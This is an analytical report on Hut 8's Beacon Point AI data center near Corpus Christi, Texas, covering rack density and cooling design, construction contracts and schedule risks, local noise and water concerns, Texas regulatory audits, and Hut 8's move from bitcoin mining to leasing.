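Phase 1 is one building with six data halls that provide a total of 352 MW of IT capacity. The site covers about 521 acres (2.1 square kilometers), according to the filing Hut 8 made when it offered the project notes. Jacobs manages construction, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, supports the systems inside. Hut 8 has never finished an AI data center of this size.

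### From 224 MW to 352 MW

Hut 8 sized its original 224 MW design for the chips in commercial use at the time. In its May announcement, it attributed the 57% increase in capacity, on the same land and grid connection, to Nvidia's DSX reference design, which puts much more power into each rack (the cabinet that holds the computers).

Hut 8 may have planned for a similar number of more powerful racks, since the increase in capacity is about what a new generation of chips would require. The announcement gives no figures for rack power, but a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts (kW), so 224 MW could run about 1,720 of them. The same number of racks would use 352 MW if each drew about 204 kW, which is close to the power of a rack in the next generation, Vera Rubin. This estimate ignores storage and network equipment, which also use some of the IT capacity.

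The extra 128 MW would bring in about $3.6 billion of extra rent over the base term. If Hut 8's cost guidance refers to IT capacity, that extra capacity would cost $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion. The actual cost could be lower, because Hut 8 had to pay for the land and grid connection anyway.

### What DSX covers

A reference design is a template that a supplier publishes and builders adapt to their own sites. Nvidia introduced its DSX reference design in October 2025 for data centers of around a gigawatt, with Jacobs and Vertiv among its partners. It covers racks, cooling, power supply and a digital model of the whole facility. Hut 8 has not published its version for Beacon Point, so the details here come from Nvidia's general plans.

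Nvidia expects rack power to keep rising. In March 2025 it announced a rack for the second half of 2027 that would draw about 600 kW, almost five times as much as a Blackwell rack. Phase 1 could power fewer than 600 of these racks.

Air can't practically cool such racks. To remove 200 kW of heat with air that warms by 10°C, fans would need to push about 17 cubic meters through the rack every second. Water warming by the same amount would remove that heat at just under 5 liters per second. Pumps therefore send liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, and heat exchangers pass the heat to a second loop that carries it out of the building.

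Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin racks can use liquid supplied at 45°C. Even on very hot afternoons, the air in Corpus Christi is cooler than that, so large outdoor coolers could in principle remove the heat without refrigeration. Doing so would save electricity when the grid connection is under the most strain. Hofmann (2026) reported in *Beacon Point AI* that Hut 8 plans a closed loop, which reuses the same liquid.

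Liquid cooling leaves little time to react if a pump stops. If a 200 kW rack had 100 liters of water in its loop, the water would warm by 10°C in about 21 seconds. The pumps, like the computers, need backup power that takes over immediately, before a diesel generator can start.

Denser racks also need different wiring. Current equals power divided by voltage, so at the roughly 54 volts used inside Nvidia's present racks, a 200 kW rack carries about 3,700 amperes. A 600 kW rack would carry about 11,100 amperes, which would require very thick copper bars. Nvidia plans to supply its later racks with 800 volts of direct current, which would reduce the current in a 600 kW rack to 750 amperes.

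Nvidia planned to introduce the 800-volt system in 2027, the year the first Beacon Point hall is due. Hut 8 did not specify in its May announcement which system the building will use. If the halls start with the older system, much of the electrical equipment may have to be replaced when the tenant installs later chips. With the 800-volt system, contractors would be working on a tight schedule with equipment that has a short operating record.

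The digital model, often called a digital twin, combines a three-dimensional plan with simulations of heat and power. Before installation, engineers can use it to find a pipe that runs through a cable route or to simulate a pump failure in summer heat. Jacobs chief executive Bob Pragada says the company is using the technology at Beacon Point. It should reduce rework, but it can't speed up late transformer deliveries.

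### Building for one supplier's chips

The lease will probably outlast any design for AI racks. The land, grid connection and steel frame would suit almost any computer, but replacing the pipes, pumps and electrical equipment would be expensive and would take halls out of use.

A future user could also want less dense racks. If the building has room for about 1,720 racks, as estimated above, racks drawing 130 kW each would fill the floor at 224 MW and leave 128 MW unused. A chip that needed cooler liquid would require refrigeration, which would use some of the 500 MW from the grid and could leave less for the computers.

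The tenant bears most of this risk during the base term. If the tenant is Nvidia, the company that wrote the design also bears most of the cost of a mismatch. Hut 8 faces the risk from about 2042, when the tenant can leave, or earlier if the tenant defaults.

### Who does what

In the May announcement, Hut 8 names Jacobs as the lead for engineering, procurement and construction management (EPCM). Jacobs oversees the design, equipment purchases and contractors on site. Hut 8 describes Vertiv's role less specifically, as supporting the "critical digital infrastructure systems". Vertiv's chief executive, Giordano Albertazzi, mentions power, cooling and manufacturing. Hut 8 owns the project through its subsidiary and has to keep the builders, AEP Texas and the tenant on the same schedule.

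Hut 8 uses the same partners at River Bend. When it announced that lease, Hut 8 said it had designed the arrangement to "de-risk project delivery." Experienced partners make some mistakes less likely, but the contracts determine who pays for those that still happen.

Under a fixed-price contract for engineering, procurement and construction (EPC), one company promises a finished building for an agreed sum. Under a typical EPCM contract, the owner pays a manager a fee and pays the builders and equipment suppliers separately, often under contracts in its own name. The two arrangements usually divide the costs as follows:

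| What happens | Fixed-price EPC | Typical EPCM |
|---|---|---|
| Steel costs $50 million more than planned | The contractor pays | The owner pays, unless the steel supplier agreed to a fixed price |
| Late steelwork keeps the electricians waiting | The contractor pays | The owner usually compensates the electricians and tries to recover the money from the steel company |
| The owner changes the design | The owner pays | The owner pays |
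| The work costs less than planned | The contractor keeps the saving | The owner keeps the saving |

An owner might still prefer EPCM because a contractor that accepts a fixed price adds a margin for the risk and usually wants a nearly complete design before quoting one. With EPCM, crews can begin the foundations while engineers are still designing the electrical rooms. This suits a developer that has little time and whose main customer keeps changing the rack design.

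The Jacobs agreement may not be a typical EPCM contract. King & Spalding, which negotiated it for Hut 8, puts its value in the billions of dollars. A management fee alone would be far smaller, $175 million at an illustrative 5% of a $3.5 billion project. The agreement therefore probably includes construction, with Jacobs hiring and paying at least some of the builders.

That still doesn't show who would pay for a cost overrun. Jacobs could pass every cost on to Hut 8's subsidiary, or it may have agreed to a maximum price and have to pay anything above it. The law firm does not mention a fixed or maximum price. Hut 8's June filing calls the project a "turnkey data center". Builders often use "turnkey" for fixed-price contracts, but here it describes the building that the notes will pay for, not the construction contract.

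Without evidence of a price cap, it is safer to assume that Hut 8's subsidiary bears most of the risk of higher costs. Hut 8 may have reduced that risk by agreeing on fixed prices for individual parts of the work. If Jacobs bears the risk instead, a sharp rise in costs might lead it to report a loss on a large data center project.

### From groundworks to handover

Crews first level the ground, lay drains and underground pipes, and build the foundations. They then put up the steel frame and pour the concrete floor. Once part of the building has a roof, electricians and pipefitters can start work there while other crews continue on the rest. Meanwhile, another team builds the substation, which has to be ready to receive power in the first quarter of 2027.

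Manufacturers test large equipment in the factory, and crews check it again after delivery and installation. Once grid power is available, they run each system separately and then all of them together. Engineers use heaters in place of the computers to test a hall at full load before the tenant installs any chips. They also cut the power on purpose to see whether the batteries, generators and pumps respond correctly. Hut 8 expects to hand over the first hall in the third quarter of 2027.

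Public information about progress at Beacon Point is fairly general. Hut 8 announced in July that construction had begun, and in its November results it again described its contracted projects as on the way to delivery. Those statements are consistent with the schedule, but they don't identify a stage of construction that outsiders could check.

River Bend is a rough guide because Hut 8 has given more detail about it and expects to deliver the first hall there in the second quarter of 2027, one quarter earlier than at Beacon Point. The table's River Bend dates come from Hut 8's August call with analysts. The last column adds three months to those dates and is not a company forecast.

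| Stage | River Bend | Beacon Point at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Steel frame begins | Early June 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| Substation steel begins | Mid-July 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
| Concrete floor begins | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Foundations complete | End of August 2026 (forecast) | End of November 2026 |

If Beacon Point is keeping pace with River Bend, its steel frame should be clearly visible by December 2026. Photographs showing only foundations would suggest it is behind. The comparison is inexact because Phase 1 has 44% more IT capacity than the River Bend building, and its contractors may do the work in a different order or finish one hall early and leave the other five for later.

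### What could cause a delay

Converge Digest, a trade publication, lists equipment, labor, construction and the grid connection among the risks at Beacon Point. Hut 8 warns of similar problems in its announcements.

Large transformers have some of the longest delivery times, averaging 128 weeks in mid-2025 according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. At that rate, a transformer ordered on the day Hut 8 announced the lease would arrive in October 2028, more than a year after the first hall is due. By July, Hut 8 had bought the equipment with the longest delivery times, so it must have ordered early or found a faster supplier. A transformer could still arrive late or fail its tests.

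Switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, is harder to judge. A data center needs it in many places, and one missing panel can stop crews from testing everything connected to it. The move to denser racks increases the risk of such delays if it changes the specifications after Hut 8 has placed its orders. Public records do not show how much of the halls' equipment Hut 8 had bought before the redesign.

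Construction workers were scarce in 2026. Associated Builders and Contractors, a US trade group, estimated that the industry needed about 349,000 more that year. Corpus Christi has many workers with experience in refineries and gas export terminals, and Aaron Bowman, who heads the local economic development corporation, considers the region's workforce a good match for Beacon Point. But those plants and other data centers need the same electricians and pipefitters, so Hut 8 might have to pay more overtime or bring in workers from farther away.

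Weather can delay a data center early in construction. In late 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a landlord had fallen behind schedule. The Wall Street Journal later reported that rain and wind had delayed concrete work at a data center in Denton, Texas, which Core Scientific, a company that began in bitcoin mining like Hut 8, was building for CoreWeave. Nueces County also gets hurricanes, and the first hall is due in the third quarter, which includes the peak of the season. A storm could interrupt the final tests.

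Late problems are the hardest to recover from. If a cooling loop leaked during tests in July 2027, contractors might have to drain it, repair it and repeat several tests. The spare time in Hut 8's schedule could absorb a few weeks of such work, but it could run out quickly if energization had already slipped to late March or beyond.

### Hut 8's record so far

Hut 8 met its deadline for an earlier large project, Vega, a 205 MW bitcoin mining site in Texas. In February 2025, Hut 8 (2025) expected to energize the site in the second quarter of that year, and it did so, according to DataCentre Solutions' *Hut 8 Corp. financial milestones in Q2 2025* (2025). Hut 8 designed Vega itself and said that prospective partners increasingly saw it as a prototype for AI buildings.

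Vega shows that Hut 8 can bring a large electrical load online. It is weaker evidence that the company can finish an AI data center, because bitcoin miners can tolerate interruptions and need much less backup equipment. On the August call, Mark Eidelman, Hut 8's head of investor relations, told Genoot that investors worried most about execution, because Hut 8 had not yet delivered projects of this size, on this timeline, for customers like these. Genoot replied that most of the important decisions come before construction, and that the company uses one schedule for permits, purchases, site work and power.

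River Bend is a better test, and its record is mixed. In November 2025, Genoot said the site was on track to begin operating in late 2026, according to TodayOnChain's summary of a report in The Block. A month later, when Hut 8 signed the tenant, it expected to deliver the first hall in the second quarter of 2027, roughly two quarters after the earlier date. This is not necessarily a construction delay, because Hut 8 had no tenant when it gave the earlier date, and the building may have changed to suit the one it found. But the change suggests that Hut 8's dates are less reliable before it signs a lease than after.

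Since then, Hut 8 has reported steady progress. By August, crews were working on the steel, foundations and substation at the same time. In October, a Baton Rouge restaurant was making hundreds of meals a day for workers at Hut 8's site in West Feliciana Parish, where River Bend is, according to *This Baton Rouge restaurant is helping feed Hut 8’s data center crews* (Lowe, 2026). That suggests a large workforce but doesn't show whether the work is on time.

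Hut 8 also held a groundbreaking ceremony in the parish on 5 October, four months after the River Bend steelwork began. A photo caption in *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC months before Louisiana data center* (Hawkins, 2026) gives the site's name as "West Bend", which could be an error or the name of another project. Either way, the ceremony's date doesn't reliably show when work on River Bend started.

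The new lease announced on 1 December adds to Hut 8's workload. Hut 8 (2026) calls that project its first in-house AI data center build-out, and secwatch.observer reports that a Hut 8 affiliate will do the work. This would give Hut 8 more control, but it could not rely on Jacobs to manage the job. The project is also due in the same quarter as River Bend's first hall and just before Beacon Point's. If one project runs into trouble, Hut 8 may have to move its own managers from another, even though each has separate funding.

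River Bend should be the first real evidence of whether the Jacobs arrangement works. If Hut 8 hands over a hall there by the end of June 2027 and the tenant accepts it, the third-quarter date at Beacon Point will look much more credible. A delay at River Bend caused by a late local power line would have little bearing on Beacon Point, but failed cooling tests or a shortage of Vertiv equipment could easily affect both sites.

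## What neighbors and the state of Texas ask of the project

People in Calallen, next to the site, can object to Beacon Point but have no formal way to stop it. The site is just outside Robstown's city limits, and KRIS 6 News reported in June that the project needs neither city nor county approval. Texas counties have no general power to zone land. Hill County tried to pause new data centers anyway, then dropped its moratorium after a developer sued, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). State regulators have much more power over Beacon Point because they can refuse to connect it to the grid.

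### Noise

Two Calallen residents, Troy Sample and Tricia Munoz, told KRIS 6 News in June that noise was among their biggest concerns. Sample has lived there for more than 30 years, already hears industrial noise and does not expect to be able to move. Munoz works from home and left another community partly to get away from its data centers. At a school board meeting on 24 August, one resident objected to building near a grade school. Another said noise was giving people headaches at least three miles away, according to KRIS 6 News' *Hut8 presents Beacon Point data center plans to Calallen ISD board* (2026). The source of that noise is unclear, and Beacon Point had no computers running at the time.

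Hut 8 says on its website that it designed the facility for "minimal noise disruption". Outside firms are studying the likely noise, and the company promises to reduce it "if necessary" but gives no decibel limit. Munoz was unconvinced by the company's assurances, saying, "Unless it's in writing, it doesn't happen."

Reports of noise from other data centers are mixed. In Vineland, New Jersey, neighbors of a data center that will reach 300 MW complain of a constant loud hum, New Jersey 101.5 reports. The developer blames construction and says it isn't breaking any noise ordinance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That site is designed to get 85% of its power from its own generators, while Beacon Point would normally run generators only as backup. In KSL's *Some data center companies are working to be 'good neighbors'*, reporters heard nothing in the neighborhood closest to another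 data center.

Saving water can make noise harder to control. Cooling with outside air uses little water but needs a lot of fan power and works less well in warm weather, according to Route Fifty's *A data center could be coming to an upstate New York town* (2025). The fans at Beacon Point would therefore run hardest in summer. A second building with equally loud fans would add about 3 decibels for a neighbor halfway between the two. A noise study that uses only the usual decibel scale could understate the problem, because that scale gives little weight to low-pitched hum, which passes through walls easily.

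State law does little to protect neighbors from noise. Texas presumes that a noise is unreasonable only if, after an official warning, it exceeds 85 decibels, which is about as loud as a lawn mower. A much quieter steady hum could keep people awake. Residents could still sue for nuisance, and nighttime noise measurements taken before the first hall opens would help them show what had changed.

### Water

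Beacon Point's closed cooling loop will reuse the same liquid in sealed pipes, whereas many data centers cool by evaporating water. Removing 352 MW of heat by evaporation would take about 3.3 million gallons a day. Hailey Miller, a regulatory affairs director at Hut 8, told KRIS 6 News that the loop holds about 1.8 million gallons, apparently for Phase 1 alone. Evaporation would use that much in about 13 hours, so the design could save a great deal of water.

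Miller also promised that Hut 8 would "under no circumstance" use municipal water for cooling, even in an emergency. The promise does not cover several other uses of water.

Hut 8 will truck in the initial fill from outside Nueces County and expects to replace it every four to seven years. At 6,000 gallons a truck, the fill would take about 300 loads. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that another Texas developer planned a much larger fill of 95 million gallons for a project called Comanche Circle, although the developer later disputed a figure in its water request. That project and two smaller ones could together use 3 gigawatts. At the same volume per gigawatt, Phase 1 would need about 16 million gallons, so it would be useful to see the engineering behind Hut 8's smaller figure.

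Hut 8 has not named the source of its water. Corpus Christi's main reservoirs extend well beyond Nueces County, and the city sells water to neighboring communities, so a truck filled outside the county could still carry water from the city's strained system.

Restrooms and sinks will use municipal water, about 10,000 gallons a day for each phase. Both phases together would use as much as 67 average US households, by the Tribune's conversion. At that rate, each building would use in six months as much municipal water as its cooling loop holds. The estimate comes to 87 gallons a day for each permanent worker, which is high for restrooms and sinks, so it probably includes visitors or a safety margin.

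Power stations also use water, and UnHerd notes that figures for data center cooling leave it out. A gas-fired plant with a cooling tower typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If Phase 1 drew 422 MW, all from such plants, they would evaporate about 2 million gallons a day. The real figure should be lower because wind and solar farms supply much of Texas's electricity and use almost no water. Most of the power stations are also outside Nueces County.

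Guajardo reports that Hector Gonzales of the Coastal Watch Association, a local conservation group, suspects wastewater from the site will go to the nearby O.N. Stevens plant. That plant makes drinking water, so it would not normally receive sewage. His question about disposal is still fair, because cooling liquid usually contains anti-corrosion chemicals and Hut 8 will have to drain it every few years.

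The project's water use matters because Nueces County was under Stage 3 drought restrictions in June, close to a declared water emergency. Local leaders warned that the region could struggle to meet demand by December. Hut 8's stated use of municipal water is too small to cause such a shortage. A switch to evaporative cooling could use enough water to contribute to one, and the increase would quickly show up on the site's water meter.

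### The grid and further development

Sample also worried about how much power the site would draw. Miller answered that in an emergency, homes, hospitals and schools would get electricity well before Beacon Point. The emergency cuts in Senate Bill 6 partly support this, but they do not guarantee that homes would stay connected.

Hut 8 cites studies by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Charles River Associates that found no clear evidence that data centers directly raise residential electricity rates. The company adds that large customers can spread fixed costs over more users. Even if both points have been true in the past, they might not hold if Texas connects many gigawatt-sized campuses within a few years.

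Munoz predicted more data centers, saying, "Once they put one in, they're going to keep coming in." Hut 8 announced the second lease about six weeks later, though it had already presented the May lease as the first phase of a larger campus. KRIS 6 News' local report from May, *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion lease for AI data center campus*, mentions room for expansion on the 525 acres. The two phases use the whole grid connection, so a third would need more grid capacity or its own generators.

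### Jobs and taxes

Hut 8 expects most of the jobs to last only as long as construction:

| | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | About 945 | About 115 |
| Phase 2 | About 945 | About 115 |
| Both | About 1,900 | About 230 |

Some workers may move from the first building to the second, so fewer than 1,900 people may fill the 1,900 jobs. Hut 8 is talking to local colleges about training, but it has not published a minimum share of jobs for local residents.

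Miller also predicted "hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue within the community", without giving a period. At an illustrative property tax rate of 2%, the tax on a $3.5 billion building would be $70 million in its first year, so the total for two such buildings could reach $200 million within two years. The tenant would pay the tax under the triple-net lease. Robstown would collect no property tax on land outside its limits. Texas takes back some of the operating taxes raised by school districts with a lot of taxable property per pupil, so local schools might keep much less than they collect.

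The tax revenue also depends on any discounts. Hut 8 declined to tell KRIS 6 News whether it had sought or received a tax abatement, a temporary cut in property tax, although according to the article's fact box it had done neither. County Judge Connie Scott, who heads the county government, said the county could not have granted one because its abatement policy was out of date at the time. Hut 8 (2026) lists no local incentive among the highlights of its May announcement, in the version posted by the regional economic development corporation. Scott's statement is the best evidence that the county had given no discount by June, but it does not cover later deals or other taxing bodies.

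Without an abatement, the county collects more tax but has less to bargain with. Officials in Angelina County also cannot block a data center, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the county judge there hoped to use a proposed abatement to win noise limits and landscaped buffers.

Corpus Christi has already had trouble with this kind of bargain. In 2022 it removed 75 acres from its city limits for a bitcoin mine. According to The Texas Observer, the city stood to lose more than $70.5 million in tax over ten years and collect $32 million to $50 million in fees. *Corpus Christi City Council clashes over cryptocurrency mining plant agreement* (Bishop, 2026) reported that a rewritten 2024 agreement then left some of the promised details unclear.

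A state tax break could be worth more than any local one. Texas waives its 6.25% sales tax on equipment for data centers that meet certain investment and job requirements. If Phase 1 qualified and held $12 billion to $17 billion of Nvidia equipment, the exemption would save the buyer roughly $750 million to $1.1 billion.

### What Governor Abbott ordered

On 3 August, Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process. They must finish the audit before any project "moves forward" and deny a connection to any that does not meet their requirements, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Abbott's announcement sets no deadline. The Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’* reports that the December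 target came from ERCOT, which told the commission it had 250 to 300 projects to audit.

The order does not affect data centers already running, according to the law firm Linklaters. Beacon Point was under construction but had no power, and Hut 8 had already submitted information for ERCOT's new review, so the audit very probably covers it. The pause applied to grid approvals, so crews could keep building. The audit would become a problem if it were still unfinished in early 2027, when Hut 8 would need ERCOT's permission to switch on the power.

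Regulators must collect five kinds of information from each project. Hut 8 may have given them more than it has told the public:

| Subject of the audit | What Hut 8 has said publicly about Beacon Point |
|---|---|
| Tax breaks and other public money | Declined in June to answer a question about abatements |
| Power use and on-site generation | 1,000 MW from the grid, plus backup generation of unstated size |
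| Water use, sources and cooling | Closed loop, about 10,000 gallons of municipal water a day per phase, outside source unnamed |
| Noise, light, traffic and distance from neighbors | Noise study under way, no published limit |
| Ownership | A Hut 8 subsidiary owns Phase 1 |

Abbott's announcement sets no standard for most of the answers developers must give. For example, a developer must describe its noise controls but does not have to meet a specific noise level.

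### Hut 8's response and the state's next steps

In Hut 8's response on 10 August, chief executive Asher Genoot applauded the directive and called it consistent with how the company develops sites, Guajardo reports. The release included supportive statements from the county sheriff, the president of Del Mar College and Scot Hafley, superintendent of the Calallen school district. Two weeks later, after the board meeting, Hafley told reporters that the district was "learning right alongside everyone". The endorsements show support among local leaders but do not provide the written limits the neighbors requested.

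On 21 September, Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing data center permits until ERCOT finished its audit (Lopez, 2026, *Abbott directs TCEQ to pause data center permits*). The pause could have affected Beacon Point's backup generators, which need air permits. According to a post by ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, emergency diesel generators can qualify under a general rule that requires no individual public notice or hearing. So neighbors might not hear about the generators before they are installed.

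Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). TCEQ said it was complying, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026).

Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that TCEQ had resumed reviewing permits by 18 November. Because Abbott had tied the pause to ERCOT's audit, the audit may have been finished or nearly finished by then. As of 5 December 2026, no audit result for Beacon Point is public.

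### Which demands could bind Beacon Point

The governor's letter matters because the agencies that received it already control grid connections and permits, although it creates no new law for developers. On 10 June, Abbott had told the commission to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, but left cooling, setbacks and noise to future legislation, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). The commission's chairman agreed in July that fuller regulation would require new laws, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

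| Demand | Force at Beacon Point in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supply the audit information | Binding, because ERCOT can withhold the connection |
| Pay for grid equipment built for the site | Binding through commission rules and the AEP Texas agreement |
| Cut power use in an emergency | Probably binding under Senate Bill 6 |
| Obtain air permits for generators | Binding under existing environmental law |
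| Use water-efficient cooling | A request, which Hut 8 says its design already meets |
| Add generating capacity to the grid | A request |
| Keep a set distance from homes and limit noise | A request, apart from the weak general noise law |
| Use no municipal water for cooling | Hut 8's own promise, enforceable only if a contract or permit includes it |

Requests can still have an effect. The developer Diode withdrew an East Texas project that fell short of Abbott's expectations, and Abbott said other developers that refused to meet them should do the same, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards*. Hut 8 has already borrowed $4.25 billion and signed two leases, so making changes would cost it far less than withdrawing.

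The commission and ERCOT also want data centers to help lower household electricity bills, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). If they do this by raising data centers' delivery charges, the tenant would probably pay the increase.

The next legislature meets from 12 January 2027 until the end of May. Rains describes Abbott as "outgoing", so he would not be governor for most of the session. Most new Texas laws take effect around 1 September, unless a two-thirds majority votes for an earlier date. The first hall at Beacon Point is due in the same quarter. Lawmakers often exempt existing buildings from new setback rules, but they could still apply noise limits or water reporting requirements to a data center that had just opened.

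## What the lease changes for Hut 8

Once tenants move in, rent should replace bitcoin mining as Hut 8's main source of income. In the third quarter of 2026, about 89% of the company's revenue still came from mining, and none came from AI leases.

### From miner to landlord

Hut 8 began in Canada in 2017 as a bitcoin miner. In 2023 it merged with US Bitcoin Corp, an American company that ran mining sites for itself and for others. Controlling sites and power became a larger part of its business, and Hut 8 now calls itself an energy infrastructure platform.

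In March 2025 Hut 8 moved most of its mining machines into American Bitcoin, which President Trump's sons Eric and Donald Jr. helped found. Hut 8 kept a majority of the shares. American Bitcoin went public that September and runs its machines at Hut 8's sites, according to Blockspace's *American Bitcoin purchases 3.05 EH/s for Hut 8’s reactivated Drumheller site*. It sells some of the bitcoin it mines to pay its bills and keeps the rest.

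After the split, American Bitcoin was the main customer for Hut 8's sites. Hut 8 signed its first AI tenant nine months later, at River Bend.

### How mining income differs from rent

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to add the next batch of transactions to a public ledger. The winner receives new coins and the transaction fees. The system releases only about 450 new coins a day no matter how many machines are running, so a miner's share shrinks when its rivals expand. American Bitcoin mined 891 coins in the third quarter, about 2% of all new coins.

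Its income can fall even when bitcoin's price barely moves. Basis Desk's *American Bitcoin Posts $126M Q3 Profit, Holds 8,427 BTC* (2026) compares the second and third quarters:

| American Bitcoin | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins mined | 932 | 891 |
| Revenue per coin | $71,900 | $71,100 |
| Direct cost per coin | $36,500 | $42,100 |
| Mining revenue | $67.0 million | $63.4 million |
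| Gross margin | 49% | 41% |

Gross profit fell by about $7 million, to $25.8 million. Roughly $5 million of that drop came from the higher cost per coin, which American Bitcoin attributed to summer power rates.

Over a longer period, bitcoin's price can matter much more. The rival miner HIVE produced 49% more coins in the third quarter than a year earlier, but its mining revenue fell 7.4%, to $76 million, according to Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026). Those figures imply that HIVE's revenue per coin fell from about $114,000 to $71,000.

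The number of new coins also halves about every four years. The next cut is due around spring 2028, when Hut 8 expects to hand over the first hall of Phase 2. Unless bitcoin's price rises or competitors shut down, American Bitcoin's revenue would then roughly halve, while the base rent at Phase 1 would go up by 3%.

Rent is steadier than mining income, but it starts much later. A miner can earn coins soon after plugging in its first machines, whereas Hut 8 has to finish a data hall before Phase 1 earns anything. Hut 8 also gives up the chance of a windfall, because the rent stays the same even if bitcoin's price doubles.

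### Why Beacon Point went to an AI tenant

Hut 8 says it redirected the site as demand for power grew. The rent makes that decision easy to understand, at least at 2026 bitcoin prices.

American Bitcoin's machines probably draw about 450 MW, if they are as efficient as most recent models. At that draw, the company's annualized third-quarter gross profit is about $230,000 per megawatt. Phase 1 should bring in about $1.05 million of rent per megawatt of utility capacity in its first full year, of which about $530,000 would remain after interest on the project notes.

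The real gap is wider because this measure of mining profit excludes the cost of the machines, which lose value quickly. At the end of September, American Bitcoin had pledged about 3,090 of its coins to the manufacturer Bitmain for equipment. Those coins would be worth about $189 million at the 1 December price.

Bitcoin would have to sell for about $110,000 for mining to earn as much per megawatt as Phase 1 would after interest, if American Bitcoin mined the same number of coins at the same cost. HIVE's revenue per coin was above that level as recently as the third quarter of 2025, so the choice would have looked much closer on this measure a year earlier.

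The comparison also changes in 2030, when Hut 8's subsidiary has to start repaying the notes. If the payments are equal, Phase 1 would have about $160,000 per megawatt left that year, less than mining earned in late 2026. But Hut 8 would be paying off a building it owns and would have about 12 more years of rent under contract.

Bondholders lent $4.25 billion against the lease. They probably would not lend as much for 12 years or more against future bitcoin production, because no customer has agreed to buy the bitcoin at a fixed price.

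Hut 8 switched Beacon Point away from mining before installing any machines there, so it had no operation to shut down. By contrast, it has to pay American Bitcoin to leave the site it leased in December 2026.

### The other AI leases

Hut 8's first AI tenant, at River Bend in Louisiana, is a subsidiary of the cloud company Fluidstack. In a filing on 17 December 2025, Hut 8 said Google would back all the rent and certain other obligations. Google's backing covers the 15-year base term, so it might not extend to a renewal.

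The lease of 1 December 2026 is with a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models available. EconoTimes reports that Hut 8 has not disclosed the tenant's name, the location or the utility supplying the power.

| | River Bend | Beacon Point, both phases | December 2026 lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 245 MW of IT capacity | 704 MW of IT capacity | About 200 MW of utility capacity |
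| Base term | 15 years | 15 years | 18 years |
| Base-term contract value | $7.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Who owes the rent | Fluidstack subsidiary, with Google's backing | Unnamed company, reportedly Nvidia | Unnamed AI developer |
| Delivery forecast | First hall in second quarter of 2027 | First hall in third quarter of 2027 | Completion in second quarter of 2027 |

The December lease makes Hut 8 less dependent on the Beacon Point tenant, whose share of the base-term rent drops from almost three-quarters to between 55% and 60%. The exact share depends on which lease accounts for the unexplained $1.6 billion in Hut 8's total. EconoTimes found that the quarterly filing of 4 November still gave the old total of $26.6 billion, so the change probably happened during November.

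The new tenant may also be less creditworthy than the other two. Many AI developers spend far more than they earn, and Hut 8 has not announced a credit rating or a guarantee for this tenant. Hut 8 would rely for 18 years on rent from a company that may need investors' money to pay it.

Funding is also less settled. Hut 8 expects to meet its obligations for the deal from the parent company's money or the project's cash flow. If the site has the same ratio of IT to utility capacity as Beacon Point, it would hold about 140 MW of computers and cost Hut 8 roughly $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion to build at its usual range of construction costs. The company had $234 million of unrestricted cash at the end of June, so it will probably have to borrow most of the cost or sell bitcoin.

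The attraction for the tenant is speed. "Speed to compute is increasingly a competitive differentiator," Genoot said when Hut 8 announced the lease. Hut 8 plans to finish the site within seven months of signing, whereas the first hall at Beacon Point is due about 14 to 17 months after the May lease.

### Moving out the mining machines

To free the December site, Hut 8 first had to change its agreement with American Bitcoin. Two of its subsidiaries' rights matter most: they can now order American Bitcoin out of a site on 45 days' notice, and they can do so at one site after another. Basis Desk's *Hut 8 Agrees Buyout Deal With American Bitcoin for AI Pivot* (2026), an automated account of Hut 8's filing of 1 December, gives these terms:

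- Hut 8's subsidiaries pay $25 million at the start.
- They pay up to another $25 million as they give notice and American Bitcoin leaves.
- They pay up to $410.7 million in monthly installments over 36 months, with the full amount due only if every site receives a notice. Part of this will cancel money that American Bitcoin already owes.
- They can pay the installments early at a discount of 15% a year.
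- American Bitcoin no longer has to keep its machines exclusively at Hut 8's sites.

Only the first $25 million of Hut 8's payments to American Bitcoin is unconditional, according to CoinLab's *American Bitcoin to get up to $460M from Hut 8* (2026). If Hut 8 cleared every site at once, the installments would total about $11.4 million a month. Paying them all immediately would cost about $330 million and save about $80 million, which would be a good use of cash for a company that can borrow at much less than 15%.

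Hut 8 is in effect paying American Bitcoin, a company it controls, to leave. It can't order American Bitcoin out without compensation, because outside shareholders own part of that company and would bear part of the loss. An independent special committee of the board reviewed the deal. The payments between the two companies should largely cancel out in Hut 8's consolidated accounts, but the outside shareholders will still receive their share of the benefit.

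American Bitcoin keeps its machines and can move them to sites with cheaper power, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026), but it has to find those sites first. Hut 8 gave notice for about 200 MW on 27 November, so the deadline is about 11 January 2027. If the whole fleet draws 450 MW, American Bitcoin will have to move or switch off more than two-fifths of it.

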